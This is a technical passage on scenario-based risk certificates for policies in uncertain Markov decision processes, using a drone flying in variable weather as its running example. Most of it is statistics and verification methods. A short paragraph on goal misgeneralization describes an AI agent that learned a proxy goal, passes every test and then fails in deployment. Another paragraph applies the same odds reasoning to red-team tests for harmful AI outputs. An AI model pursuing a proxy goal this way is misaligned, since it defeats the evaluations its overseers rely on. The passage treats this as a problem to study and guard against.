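The guesses a = 0.05 and e = 0.25 satisfy the inequalities for every w between 0 and 0.2, so one check covers infinitely many models. Parameter lifting does this systematically. It takes a range for each parameter and, like an interval MDP, lets the parameter have a different value at each state. An ordinary model checker can then find the highest and lowest crash probabilities, and the true values for the whole range lie between them. If the highest is within the threshold, every model in the range passes, and if the lowest is above it, every model fails. Otherwise the program splits the range and checks each part.

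In the four-state chain, the crash probability is at most 0.098 for w between 0 and 0.28, and at least 0.105 for w between 0.29 and 1. Two checks therefore settle 99% of the range. If w is uniformly distributed, the risk is certainly between 71% and 72%, so the result needs no β. A thousand random draws would leave an uncertainty of several percentage points. Unlike a bound on the risk, the method also shows which values of w are dangerous.

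Badings and colleagues used published results from parameter lifting as a baseline for their benchmarks. In the lifting results for the large anonymity protocol, which has two parameters, at least 41.1% of the parameter space satisfies the specification and at least 53.9% violates it, leaving 5% undecided. From 25,000 samples, Badings and colleagues obtained lower bounds of 42.0% and 54.4%, each with 99.99% confidence. The sampling bounds are slightly tighter, but the lifting bounds are certain, and further splitting can improve them. For the small circuit, a smaller tolerance raised the share shown to violate the specification from 73.3% to 74.7%.

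Lifting fails on larger problems because there are too many ranges to check. Cutting every parameter's range in half gives four pieces for two parameters, about a million for 20, and a number with 271 digits for the drone's 900. A program can choose which ranges to split, but Badings and colleagues report that the method still cannot handle more than tens of parameters. Lifting also measures only how much of the parameter space is safe. To turn that into a risk, the engineers would need the probability of each range, but for the drone they have only recorded days.

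## Sampled models known only through simulation runs

Many simulators can simulate the drone's flight on a sampled day but cannot provide that day's transition probabilities, because the software may be proprietary or its physics too complicated to write as a list of states. The crash probabilities then have to be estimated from simulation runs, so the guarantee must account for errors in those estimates as well as for an unlucky sample of days.

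### Estimating one day's crash probability

Statistical model checking simulates many independent runs of one model and counts how many violate the requirement. The count is binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson bound also applies here, with flights in place of days. Suppose 48 of 1,000 simulated flights crash, and the engineers accept a probability γ = 10⁻⁴ of being wrong about this day. The upper bound on the day's crash probability is 0.078, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the day passes.

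The choice of formula matters. Okamoto's bound from 1959, which many tools still use, gives 0.116 for the same flights and leaves the day unsettled. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that found other tools using formulas that are wrong more often than they should be. One is the textbook interval based on the normal distribution. After 50 flights without a crash, this interval contains only 0, yet a policy that crashes on 2% of flights has a 36% chance of flying 50 times without a crash. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough also breaks the guarantee, as does extending a sample of days until the policy is certified.

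The simulator only has to store the current run, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. But each run must end. If a time limit cuts a flight short and the specification covers what happens later, the engineers have to count that flight as a crash.

### Learning an interval model of each day

Schnitzer and colleagues worked out a combined guarantee in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. For most of their benchmarks, they drew 600 environments, trained the policy on 300 and kept the other 300 for verification, so the policy was fixed before they examined the verification environments.

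In each verification environment they recorded up to a million trajectories. For every state and action, they counted how often each next state followed and converted the frequency into an interval for the transition probability. They divided γ equally among the unknown transition probabilities, so each environment's interval MDP contains its true model with probability at least 1 − γ. These intervals reflect uncertainty about one fixed environment, whereas those of Rickard and colleagues covered the variation between environments.

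A model checker then computes the policy's worst performance over all the probabilities within the intervals. In the four-state chain from the previous section, suppose the true gust probability is 0.2 at both cells. If both learned intervals run from 0.18 to 0.22, the crash probability is at most 0.058, compared with a true value of 0.048. At γ = 10⁻⁴, learning intervals this narrow takes roughly 6,600 visits to each cell. This requires about 28,000 flights because the drone seldom reaches the cell beside the obstacle. Engineers who know that the gust probability is the same in both cells can pool the counts and need only about 4,200 flights. Counting crashes directly would take about 6,000 flights to give the same bound.

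The proof has a small gap. Schnitzer and colleagues build their intervals with a corrected version of the Wilson formula, which Budde and colleagues list as still unsound at high confidence levels. Dividing γ among thousands of transitions requires such levels. The practical effect is probably small, because taking the worst case over all the intervals is so cautious. Using Clopper–Pearson intervals instead would close the gap.

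### Allowing for a few wrong bounds

Each of the N verification environments now has a lower bound on the policy's performance, and Schnitzer and colleagues take the lowest of these as the certified level. If all the bounds are correct, the worst-of-N argument applies. But with N = 300 and γ = 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%, which already exceeds the overall error probability of β = 1% that they wanted.

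Their remedy is to allow up to j wrong bounds. The lowest learned bound is then still no higher than the (j + 1)th worst true performance, whichever bounds are wrong. The risk is therefore no greater than if the engineers had known every performance exactly and discarded the j worst. Let pⱼ be the probability that more than j bounds are wrong:

pⱼ = 1 − Σ (i = 0 to j) C(N, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The bound on the risk is the ε that solves

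Σ (i = 0 to j) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β − pⱼ

With j = 1, p₁ is about 0.04% and ε is 2.2%. With j = 2, ε is 2.8%. The published figure of 0.027 appears to correspond to j = 2, although the theorem allows the lower value of 2.2%. If the performances were known exactly, ε would be 1.5%.

Setting γ to 10⁻⁵ avoids most of this increase. The intervals become only slightly wider, and the chance that any bound is wrong falls to 0.3%. This leaves 0.7% for the sampling of environments and gives ε = 1.6% with j = 0.

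The engineers can get an even tighter bound on the risk by treating drawing an environment, running the policy in it and computing the lower bound as one trial. If the policy's true performance in that environment is below some level, the computed bound is also below it with probability at least 1 − γ. A trial therefore produces a bound below the level with probability at least (1 − γ) times the risk. Because the trials are independent, the engineers can apply the usual binomial or worst-of-N bound to the computed values and divide the result by 1 − γ. For 300 environments this gives 1.5%, the same as for known performances to three decimal places. The certified level is still lower than with known performances, because the computed bounds lie below the true performances.

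### Six benchmarks

The drone in these experiments is a smaller version with 4,096 states and 15 parameters. The table shows the best policy for each benchmark, and the observed risk comes from 1,000 fresh environments. Lower values are better for the chain and for FireWire, a communication protocol. The team used only 150 verification environments for FireWire.

| Benchmark | True worst performance in the sample | Certified level | Bound on risk | Observed risk |
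|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, success probability | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft avoiding another, success probability | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Vehicle with unreliable radio, success probability | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game, expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Chain of states, expected steps | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| FireWire, probability | 0.195 | 0.197 | 5.5% | 0.4% |

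With a million trajectories per environment, the certified levels are very close to the true ones. The observed risks are far below the bounds, which is expected even if the bounds are tight. When the threshold is the worst of 300 values, the risk averages 1/301, or 0.33%, but the bound has to hold for all but the unluckiest 1% of samples.

A certificate can also be accurate when the policy is very poor. For the vehicle with the unreliable radio, a policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded with probability 0.0002 in the worst environment, and the method certified that probability. On the chain, the same kind of training did much better than the interval method, taking 127 steps compared with 485.

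Schnitzer and colleagues also discarded the worst 5 or 10 environments to raise the certified level. For 300 environments, the bounds on risk are 5.2% and 7.5%, compared with 4.3% and 6.6% when the performances are known. For the drone, the observed risks were 2.3% and 5.7%.

### Using what the transitions have in common

Pooling helps only when two transitions have exactly the same probability. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer and colleagues also use weaker relationships between transition probabilities. They assume engineers know how each transition probability depends on the parameters but not the parameters' values. Each learned interval then restricts the possible parameter values. The values that satisfy every restriction form a region that contains the true values with the chosen confidence.

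Suppose a rover communicates through two satellites with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. In one place its success probability is θ₁, which is between 0.6 and 0.8 according to the data. In another it is the average of θ₁ and θ₂, which is between 0.65 and 0.7 according to the data. Together these bounds imply that θ₂ is between 0.5 and 0.8, so the engineers can also bound the success probability in places where the rover depends on the second satellite alone, even if it has never been there.

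The team uses the region to compute a narrower interval for each transition and then solves an ordinary interval MDP. They compared this with a method that only pools identical transitions, using the same 100,000 trajectories and 99.9% confidence level for both. For a rover model with 192,000 states, pooling put the value of the best policy between 0 and 0.797, while the new method put it between 0.488 and 0.515. Computing time rose only from 92 to 115 seconds. A more exact version, which solves an optimisation problem at every state, did not finish within two hours.

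These gains depend on the assumed formulas. If the formulas are right, the probability that no parameter values satisfy all the restrictions is at most 0.1% at the confidence level used here. Finding no such values is therefore strong evidence that the formulas are wrong, though they can still be wrong when such values exist.

Each experiment covers one unknown environment, but the combined guarantee requires only a valid lower bound for each environment, so engineers could use the method on every verification day.

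### When only the outcome is visible

In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) run a finished policy several times in each sampled environment and compute a lower bound on its performance there directly from the results, without a learned model. They use Clopper–Pearson when runs either succeed or fail, and other formulas when runs receive scores with a known range. The environments can have continuous states, and the task can differ between environments.

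They tested the method on a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots whose mass and size varied, and a robot that had to visit coloured zones in a prescribed order. Their bounds held in every domain when checked against estimates from ten million runs. On the bridges, they also compared the method with learned interval MDPs, using the same environments and runs. The direct bounds were consistently tighter, and the difference grew on a larger grid, where the interval method must divide γ among more transitions.

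Their theorem uses a performance threshold fixed in advance and the number of environments whose lower bounds fall below it. Engineers can choose the number of tolerated wrong bounds after seeing the data, so the theorem divides β by N + 1. For 300 environments that all pass, with γ = 10⁻⁴ and β = 1%, it gives a risk of about 5.0%. Treating each environment and its runs as one trial gives 1.5% and makes the division unnecessary, as with Theorem 2 of Badings and colleagues.

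When both the dynamics and the disturbances are unknown, Wu and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that covers only the next time step. In the driving simulator CARLA, they certified a controller that keeps a car's speed between 20 and 60 km/h, but in a harder case two of their methods gave no valid guarantee. Risk also accumulates across steps, so at 20 steps a second, a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe region at each step could add up to a 70% chance within a minute.

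### Predicting the safety margin of a driving system

A scenario in a detailed driving simulator can take minutes to run, so engineers want more information from each run than a pass or fail. They can record a safety margin, such as the smallest distance between the car and anything else on the road. They then train a small neural network, called a surrogate, to predict this margin from the scenario's parameters, which might include the other car's speed, fog density and the sun's height.

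Next they draw fresh scenarios and find the surrogate's largest prediction error on them, λ. By the worst-of-N argument, 688 scenarios are enough to show that the error exceeds λ in at most 1% of new ones, with β = 10⁻³. The surrogate, unlike the driving system, is small enough to verify exactly. Suppose the required distance is 0.2 metres. If the verifier proves that the predicted margin minus λ is at least 0.2 metres for every combination of parameters, the car keeps its distance in all but at most 1% of scenarios.

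This bound on the risk is no better than what the engineers would get by checking that the car kept its distance in all 688 scenarios. But the surrogate also shows where the margin is small. For one driving system tested in CARLA, this analysis pointed to more danger in clear weather than in fog, perhaps because the system drove more cautiously when visibility was poor. A large λ can also be a sign of erratic behaviour, which is hard for a small network to predict. The same system, for example, sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for a distant red light.

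If the engineers keep retraining until the proof succeeds, or split the parameter ranges and test each part separately, they must divide β among the attempts. The method also assumes that the same parameters always produce the same run. Weng, Capito and colleagues warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) that visiting a situation once may not be enough when disturbances can change what happens next. In that case one run gives only a random sample of the margin, and the engineers again need several runs per scenario.

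### More days or more flights per day

With a fixed number of simulated flights, the engineers can sample more days only by simulating fewer flights on each. More flights per day tighten each day's bound, and more days reduce the uncertainty about unsampled days.

Suppose they can run 100,000 flights and set β = 10⁻³. They certify a day only if it has so few crashes that a day with a crash probability above 0.1 would have that few with probability at most γ = 1%. Suppose the policy's true crash probability is 0.05 every day, so a perfect test would pass every day. The table counts each unsettled day as a failure and divides the binomial bound by 1 − γ.

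| Flights per day | Days | Typical number of unsettled days | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 742 | 79% |
| 200 | 500 | 208 | 49% |
| 500 | 200 | 6 | 9% |
| 700 | 142 | 0 or 1 | 5% or 6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

The best plan is to make just enough flights per day to settle nearly all the days and use the remaining flights to sample new days. The number of flights needed per day depends mainly on how far the crash probability is from the threshold. If the crash probability were 0.09 instead of 0.05, each day would need about 30 times as many. The choice of γ matters less, though the value of about β/N that Schnitzer and colleagues recommend would roughly double the number of flights needed per day. Treating each day and its flights as one trial makes such a small γ unnecessary.

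Researchers in finance have studied a similar choice in nested simulation, where they draw market scenarios and simulate several price paths within each. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) credits Gordy and Juneja with the standard rule that, for a budget of Γ runs, the usual estimate improves fastest when the number of scenarios is proportional to Γ^(2/3) and the number of runs in each is proportional to Γ^(1/3). The constants of proportionality can matter more than the exponents. For a million runs, the exponents alone suggest 10,000 scenarios with 100 runs each, but a worked example in *Sample Recycling Method* (2021) uses 760 scenarios with 1,316 runs each.

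The rule doesn't carry over directly to safety certificates. In an estimate, scenarios wrongly placed above the threshold largely cancel those wrongly placed below it, so the error from having only m runs per scenario shrinks roughly as 1/m. In a certificate, every scenario too close to the threshold to classify counts against the policy. If crash probabilities are spread smoothly around the threshold, the share of such scenarios shrinks only as 1/√m. The error from sampling only N scenarios shrinks as 1/√N when some scenarios are truly unsafe, so with a large budget, m and N should grow at about the same rate.

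The engineers can also save flights by concentrating on the doubtful days. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) describes a scheme by Broadie and colleagues that gives each additional run to the scenario whose estimate is closest to the threshold relative to its error. That works for estimation, but a certificate has to account for the repeated looks at the data. The engineers can handle this simply by testing in two stages, each with an error probability of γ/2. In the example above, they could make 500 flights on each of 170 days, then 1,500 fresh flights on each of the ten or so days left unsettled. This uses about the same 100,000 flights, and if the second stage settles all the remaining days, the bound is 4%.

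If similar weather leads to similar crash probabilities, flights on one day also help estimate the crash probability on days with similar weather. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) reports that when the response is smooth enough, the number of runs per scenario can stay fixed while the number of scenarios grows with the budget. A certificate based on this result would depend on the smoothness assumption, which the binomial bound doesn't need. The assumption could fail for the drone if a slightly stronger wind were enough to push it into an obstacle.

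## What the bound assumes about how the models are drawn

Scenario bounds are distribution-free, but they depend on how the engineers draw the models. Garatti and Campi (2021), in *The risk of making decisions from data*, assume that a distribution exists and that each sampled model is drawn independently from it, without assuming any knowledge of it. Campi and colleagues call the independence assumption limiting and list changes in the distribution among the theory's structural limitations.

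The formulas use only the number of models, the number of failures or supporting models, and β, so they can't reveal a bad sample. If a policy fixed in advance passes in all 1,000 sampled models and β = 10⁻³, the zero-failure formula gives ε = 0.69%, however the engineers obtained the models.

### A thousand models from ten days

Suppose the engineers have weather records for only ten days. They make 100 slightly altered copies of each day and check the policy on all 1,000. If the copies of a day always pass or fail together, this amounts to ten tests. A policy that fails on 20% of days has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing all ten. If it passes, the engineers count 1,000 tests and wrongly state that its risk is at most 0.69%, though they meant to accept only a 0.1% chance of such an error. The correct bound for ten days is 50%.

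Copies that differ more from each other provide more evidence. Survey statisticians measure the similarity within a group by a correlation ρ, which is 1 if the members always agree and 0 if they are independent. With m models per day, the variance of the observed failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the models were independent. Dividing N by this factor gives the effective sample size, which for the 1,000 copies is 20 if ρ = 0.5, 92 if ρ = 0.1 and 503 if ρ = 0.01.

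Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that adjust for these groups of questions. If the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation.

Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives only a rough answer. Suppose 10% of the copies fail on half of all days, and none fail on the other half. The risk is 5%, ρ is about 0.053 and the effective sample size is 161, so the formula gives a 0.026% chance of a clean sample. The true chance is 0.098%, nearly four times as high, because the policy passes whenever all ten recorded days come from the half without failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found a related problem in simulated tests with grouped questions, where only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups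 had the right coverage at every sample size. A safe alternative is to count each recorded day as one trial, which fails if any of its copies fails.

Consecutive days also resemble each other. If days at least five apart are independent, the engineers can keep only every fifth day, which leaves 200 of the 1,000 and raises ε to 3.4%. Campi and colleagues suggest two other remedies. Forecast errors are often only lightly correlated from one day to the next, so the engineers can treat the errors, rather than the weather itself, as the random draws. They can also cut a long record into episodes that each begin when the weather returns to a particular state. If the weather is a Markov chain, these episodes are independent, but ε then refers to episodes rather than days.

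A weather generator fitted to the ten days can produce any number of independent models, but the evidence that those models resemble the valley's weather still comes from the same ten days.

### Drift, and weather the sampler cannot produce

Independent draws can still come from different distributions. Suppose the valley was windier for the last 50 days of a 1,000-day record, which raised the policy's risk from 0 to 5%. The policy has a 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, chance of passing on every recorded day. If it does, the engineers certify a risk of at most 0.69%, even though the next day's risk is 5%.

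The clean sample bounds the average risk over the collection period. If Rᵢ is the risk on day i, the probability of passing every day is the product of the terms 1 − Rᵢ. This product is at most (1 − R̄)ᴺ, where R̄ is the average risk, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. In the example the average is 0.25%, well within the bound. But a clean sample doesn't show how much of the average risk comes from the most recent days.

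Campi and colleagues note that the distribution is often roughly constant over a short period, or after the engineers remove seasonal trends. But a short period leaves fewer models, and with 90 clean days, ε is 7.4%.

The distribution also has to stay the same once the policy is in use. Suppose the generator never produces ice, and the policy violates the specification whenever ice forms on the rotors, which happens on 30 days a year. The policy may pass in a million sampled models, but its risk in use is at least 8.2%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that any safety evaluation must at least use test inputs that represent those in deployment. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) points out that provable guarantees are extremely hard to give without some connection between the two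 distributions. Any numerical allowance for a mismatch therefore needs an assumption about how far apart the distributions can be.

A sample that looks varied can still lack the environments where an agent fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes this problem for AI agents that have learned a proxy goal instead of the intended one. Only some environments distinguish the two goals, and these are rare in training but common in deployment. If one in 10,000 sampled environments does so, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The agent could then pass every test and fail in most of the environments it encounters in deployment.

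### Samples chosen for difficulty

Engineers often look for hard cases on purpose. Weng and colleagues distinguish testing meant to cover the whole range of driving conditions from falsification, which concentrates on dangerous events. Falsification usually finds failures faster, but it doesn't show how common they are. If a search finds 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the 4% failure rate depends on how good the search was.

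A clean result on hard cases gives a cautious bound for ordinary ones only if the engineers have correctly judged which cases are hard. For example, a policy trained on storms may pass in every storm but fail in calm fog.

If the engineers know both the density p of the distribution they care about and the density q they sampled from, they can correct the count with importance weighting. Each failing model δ counts as w(δ) = p(δ)/q(δ) failures, and the estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by N. The estimate is right on average if the engineers could have drawn every model in which the policy might fail.

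Suppose storms occur on 1% of days, but the engineers make half of their 1,000 sampled days stormy. Each stormy day then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each calm day has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the policy fails on 100 stormy days and no calm days, the raw failure rate is 10% and the weighted estimate is 0.2%. One failure on a calm day would nearly double this estimate, because it counts as much as 99 failures on stormy days.

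The variance of the estimate is (E[w²F] − R²)/N, where F is 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise, R is the risk, and E is the average over models drawn from the sampling density q. If the policy fails in 20% of storms and never on calm days, the engineers need about 1/55 as many models as they would with ordinary sampling to get the same precision. If its rare failures all happen on calm days, the variance is twice that of ordinary sampling, and it would be about 99 times that of ordinary sampling if the engineers had made 99% of their sample stormy.

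Weighting greatly reduces the effective sample size when there are many parameters. Suppose the drone's 900 parameters are independent, and the mismatch in each one increases the average squared weight by 1%. Together, the mismatches multiply it by 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,700. A sample of 10,000 models then has an effective size of about 1.3.

The binomial formula also doesn't apply to weighted counts. An exact remedy is to keep each sampled model with a probability proportional to its weight, regardless of whether the policy passed. In the storm example, the engineers keep every calm day and about 1% of the storms. The 505 or so models that remain are ordinary draws from the real weather, so the binomial bound holds for them, but the engineers have to discard nearly all their storm results.

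The engineers need far fewer models if they can prove where all the failures lie. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) constructs a rare region that contains all the possible failures and draws scenarios only from there. Suppose the engineers prove that the drone's policy can fail only in a kind of storm that occurs on one day in 1,000. If the policy passes in 1,000 such storms, its risk within them is at most 0.69%, and its overall risk is at most seven in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about a million models to show this.

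*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested reweighting on systems that may decline to answer. When 30% of requests were outside a system's scope, the precision of an outdated policy fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting raised it to 0.935 but reduced coverage, the share of requests answered, to 0.455. Weights estimated from data gave higher coverage but lower precision than exact weights.

Reweighting cannot help when the same inputs start to produce different outcomes. If the drone's rotors wear out while the weather stays the same, every weight is 1, so reweighting leaves the old results unchanged even though they are now wrong. In the study's tests of this kind of change, a 5% shift cut the system's coverage by about half, even with fresh labels. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system gave no answers.

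### Frequency and belief

For the drone in the valley, the sampling distribution describes how often each kind of weather occurs. Suppose instead that the drone will fly on a moon whose air density nobody has measured. The density has one true value, so the engineers can only draw models from a distribution that expresses what they believe about it. A bound of 1% then means that they assign a total probability of at most 1% to the densities at which the policy is unsafe. If the true density is one of these, the policy is unsafe on every flight.

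On a frequentist reading, probabilities are long-run frequencies. The real moon is not drawn repeatedly, so the 1% is just a weighted share of the candidate models. Anyone with the sampler can check that share, and reporting it does not present an opinion as a measurement. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, allow the distribution to come from operational data or from a testing assumption, and they say that their own uniform distribution is not a measured one. But the mission's managers cannot learn from the share of candidate models how likely the policy is to be unsafe on the real moon.

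A Bayesian would treat the 1% as the probability that the policy is unsafe there, which the managers can weigh against the cost of losing the drone. The engineers can also update the distribution when new measurements arrive and draw fresh models from it. The choice of distribution is a bigger weakness than sampling error, which the engineers can make as small as they like by drawing more models. In the four-state chain, the policy fails when the gust probability w is above 0.282, and two distributions that are both meant to express ignorance give different risks. The risk is 72% if all values of w between 0 and 1 are equally likely, but 92% if all values of w², the probability of two gusts in a row, are equally likely.

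The imprecise-probability approach keeps both distributions and reports a range of 72% to 92%. The range shows how much the answer depends on an arbitrary choice, but it becomes useless if the set of distributions is very broad. If the engineers allow every distribution over w, the range is 0 to 100%, and they can only check whether the policy is safe for all values, as in the worst-case methods. For a single uncertain world, reporting a range over a few defensible distributions seems best. If that range is narrow, the engineers don't need to settle which distribution is right.

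Many applications involve both frequency and belief. For example, the weather changes daily, while the climate is fixed but unknown. Suppose the engineers give 90% probability to a mild climate in which the policy's risk is 0, and 10% to a harsh one in which it is 10%. The average risk is 1%, or about four bad days a year, but the actual number will be either zero or about 37. Garatti and Campi, in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (2023), therefore define the risk separately for each possible world instead of averaging it over the prior, so a bound on this risk applies to the world the policy is actually in.

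### One environment used many times

Even when ε is a true frequency, it is the share of environments in which the policy is unsafe, not the share of uses. Suppose a household robot's policy is unsafe in 1% of homes. A robot that cleans a different home every day has a 97% chance of entering at least one unsafe home within a year. A robot that stays in one home has a 1% chance of being unsafe there, but if it is, it is unsafe every day. Both robots average 3.65 unsafe days a year. A company that sells 10,000 robots that each stay in one home can expect about 100 of them to be unsafe every day.

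Garatti and Campi interpret the risk as the long-run share of violations over independent draws, which suits a decision used many times, such as a digital filter applied to many signals. If each robot a company sells stays in one place, this share describes violations across all its customers rather than what any one customer experiences.

Repeated use also matters in environments that pass. A specification that allows a 10% chance of a crash per flight allows a near-certain crash within 100 flights. Keeping the probability of any crash in 100 independent flights below 10% requires a limit of about 0.1% per flight. The engineers should write the specification to cover the whole period the policy will spend in one environment.

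### Confidence before and after seeing the sample

Garatti and Campi contrast a seller's view of a certificate with a buyer's in their talk slides, *Data-Driven Optimization via the Scenario Approach*. With β = 10⁻⁶, a seller who certifies a million designs, each from its own sample, expects at most about one false certificate. The buyer has one design and one sample, and wants to know how likely the certificate is to be false given that sample, which the theorem does not tell them.

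The difference exists even for a policy fixed in advance. A policy with a 5% risk has a 0.1% chance of passing on 135 sampled days, while one with a 0.5% risk has a 51% chance. A clean sample therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the safer policy by about 520. If one in ten of this team's policies has the higher risk, a policy that passed has about a 0.02% chance of being one of them. If 999 in 1,000 have the higher risk, that chance is 66%. Kaur applies the same reasoning to tests for harmful outputs from AI models. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall by a factor of only about 1.3.

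When the sample also shapes the policy, the buyer would like to use the observed complexity, which is the number of models needed to reproduce the policy. Calafiore's construction shows that this is impossible without further assumptions. Garatti and Campi had found the same limit in 2023 and showed how a prior avoids it. In their example, 90% of constraints are of a common kind and 10% of a rare kind. With 20 sampled constraints, the complexity is 1 only if at least 19 are of the rare kind, which has probability 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. The solution then violates almost every common constraint, so its risk is at least 90%.

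A small prior doubt changes the conclusion. Suppose the buyer assigns a probability of one in ten million to all constraints being of the rare kind, in which case the complexity is always 1. After seeing a complexity of 1, the buyer should favour this possibility by about 55 billion to one. The risk is then below 30% with a probability of about 98%.

The general result needs a prior only for how often each complexity occurs. Let p be the unknown probability that a sample has complexity k, and let b(ε) be an upper limit, valid for every distribution, on the probability that a sample has complexity k and also leads to a risk above ε. Then

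P(risk > ε, given complexity k) ≤ E[min(p, b(ε))] / E[p]

where E is the average over the prior for p. In non-degenerate convex problems, a simple choice for b(ε) is C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, or 1 if that is smaller. Garatti and Campi call the prior mild because it concerns a short list of probabilities, whereas a full prior for the drone would have to cover every possible distribution of 900 weather parameters.

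The result depends little on the prior unless the prior makes the observed complexity very rare. Suppose a convex problem has 2,500 sampled models, the complexity is 10, and the prior treats all distributions of the complexity as equally likely. With ten variables, a sharper version of b(ε) guarantees a probability of at least 99.8% that the risk is below ε = 1%. With 1,000 variables, a complexity of 10 is very rare under this prior, and the guaranteed probability drops to 6%. Raising ε to 1.5% increases it to 99.9%.

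Garatti and Campi also tested the result on real data. They fitted the smallest box around 25 features of 500 images, found a complexity of 13, and concluded that the risk was almost certainly below 7%. They then repeated the fit on 10,000 random samples from a collection of 68,040 images. Among the samples with a complexity of 13, the observed risks agreed with the bound. Engineers who have solved similar problems can base their prior on the complexities they found.

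## Bounds that allow the deployment distribution to differ

To extend a scenario bound from the sampling distribution P to the deployment distribution P′, engineers specify an ambiguity set containing every distribution they consider possible in deployment. The set usually consists of all distributions within a stated distance of P, called the radius. A risk bound that holds for every distribution in the set also holds for P′, provided that P′ is in the set.

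Suppose the drone's policy was fixed in advance and passed on all 1,375 sampled days, which gives ε = 0.01 with β = 10⁻⁶. Let V be the set of models in which the policy violates the specification. The engineers have confidence 1 − β that P(V) is at most 0.01, and they want to know how large P′(V) could be. That depends on how they measure the distance between P and P′.

### Replacing days and changing their frequency

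The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. V is one such event, so if the deployment distribution is within ρ of the generator's, the risk in deployment is at most ε + ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.06, or from about four unsafe days a year to about 22. This assumption lets 5% of days change into anything, including weather that the generator never produces. No smaller bound is guaranteed to hold, because all the changed days might be unsafe.

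The engineers might instead assume that no kind of weather is more than L times as common in the valley as in the sampler. Every event then has at most L times its sampled probability, so the risk is at most Lε. With L = 3, the bound is 0.03. If the valley has a kind of weather that the sampler never produces, such as ice, no finite L satisfies the assumption.

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, derive L for normal distributions. When the sampling and deployment distributions have equal means and the sampling distribution has the larger standard deviation, L is its standard deviation divided by that of the deployment distribution. If the sampling distribution has the smaller standard deviation, L is infinite, because it under-represents extreme values by a factor that grows without limit as they get further from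 the mean. It is therefore better to sample from a distribution somewhat wider than the one expected in use. However, L grows quickly with the number of parameters, since the ratios for independent parameters multiply. If the sampling distribution is twice as wide in each of ten parameters, L is 1,024. Keeping L at 3 across the drone's 900 parameters would allow an average ratio of only 1.0012 in each.

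Engineers can also run the calculation backwards to find the risk level they must certify under P to keep the risk below a target throughout the ambiguity set. This level is the target minus ρ for total variation, and the target divided by L for the density ratio. They can use this stricter level in any of the scenario formulas, including the one for discarded models.

To compare the measures fairly, Heinlein and colleagues generated 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they chose the central normal distribution that needed the smallest radius to cover all 25. The table shows what the engineers would have to certify under that central distribution for a target risk of 1%. The Hellinger, Kullback–Leibler and χ² distances are other standard ways to compare two densities.

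| Measure | Radius needed | Risk to certify |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2.05 | 0.49% |
| χ² | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.19 | 0 |
| Hellinger | 0.23 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0 |

With β = 10⁻⁶, certifying a risk of at most 0.49% takes about 2,800 clean models, and certifying 0.03% takes about 46,000. No sample can certify a risk of zero, so the last three measures are useless for this target. The density ratio did best for all targets below about 40%. This is partly because the example uses normal distributions, which give every value some probability, so a sufficiently wide sampler covers every value.

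### Moving days a short distance

Total variation distance doesn't account for how much days differ. If the sampler draws from a list of recorded days and every future day differs slightly from all of them, the distance is 1, even though the policy may perform just as well.

The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the change into account. If we picture P as a heap of probability spread over the possible models, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the probability must travel to turn P into P′.

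Suppose this distance is at most μ. A cheapest rearrangement pairs each sampled model δ with a deployment model δ′, and the average distance between them is at most μ. Now pick any distance R. If the policy violates the specification in δ′, there are two possibilities. Either δ is within R of δ′, so δ lies close to a violating model, or the pair is more than R apart. Markov's inequality limits the probability of the latter to μ/R, because otherwise those pairs alone would push the average distance above μ. Therefore

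P′(V) ≤ P(V_R) + μ/R

where V_R is the enlarged violation set, which contains every model within R of a violating one.

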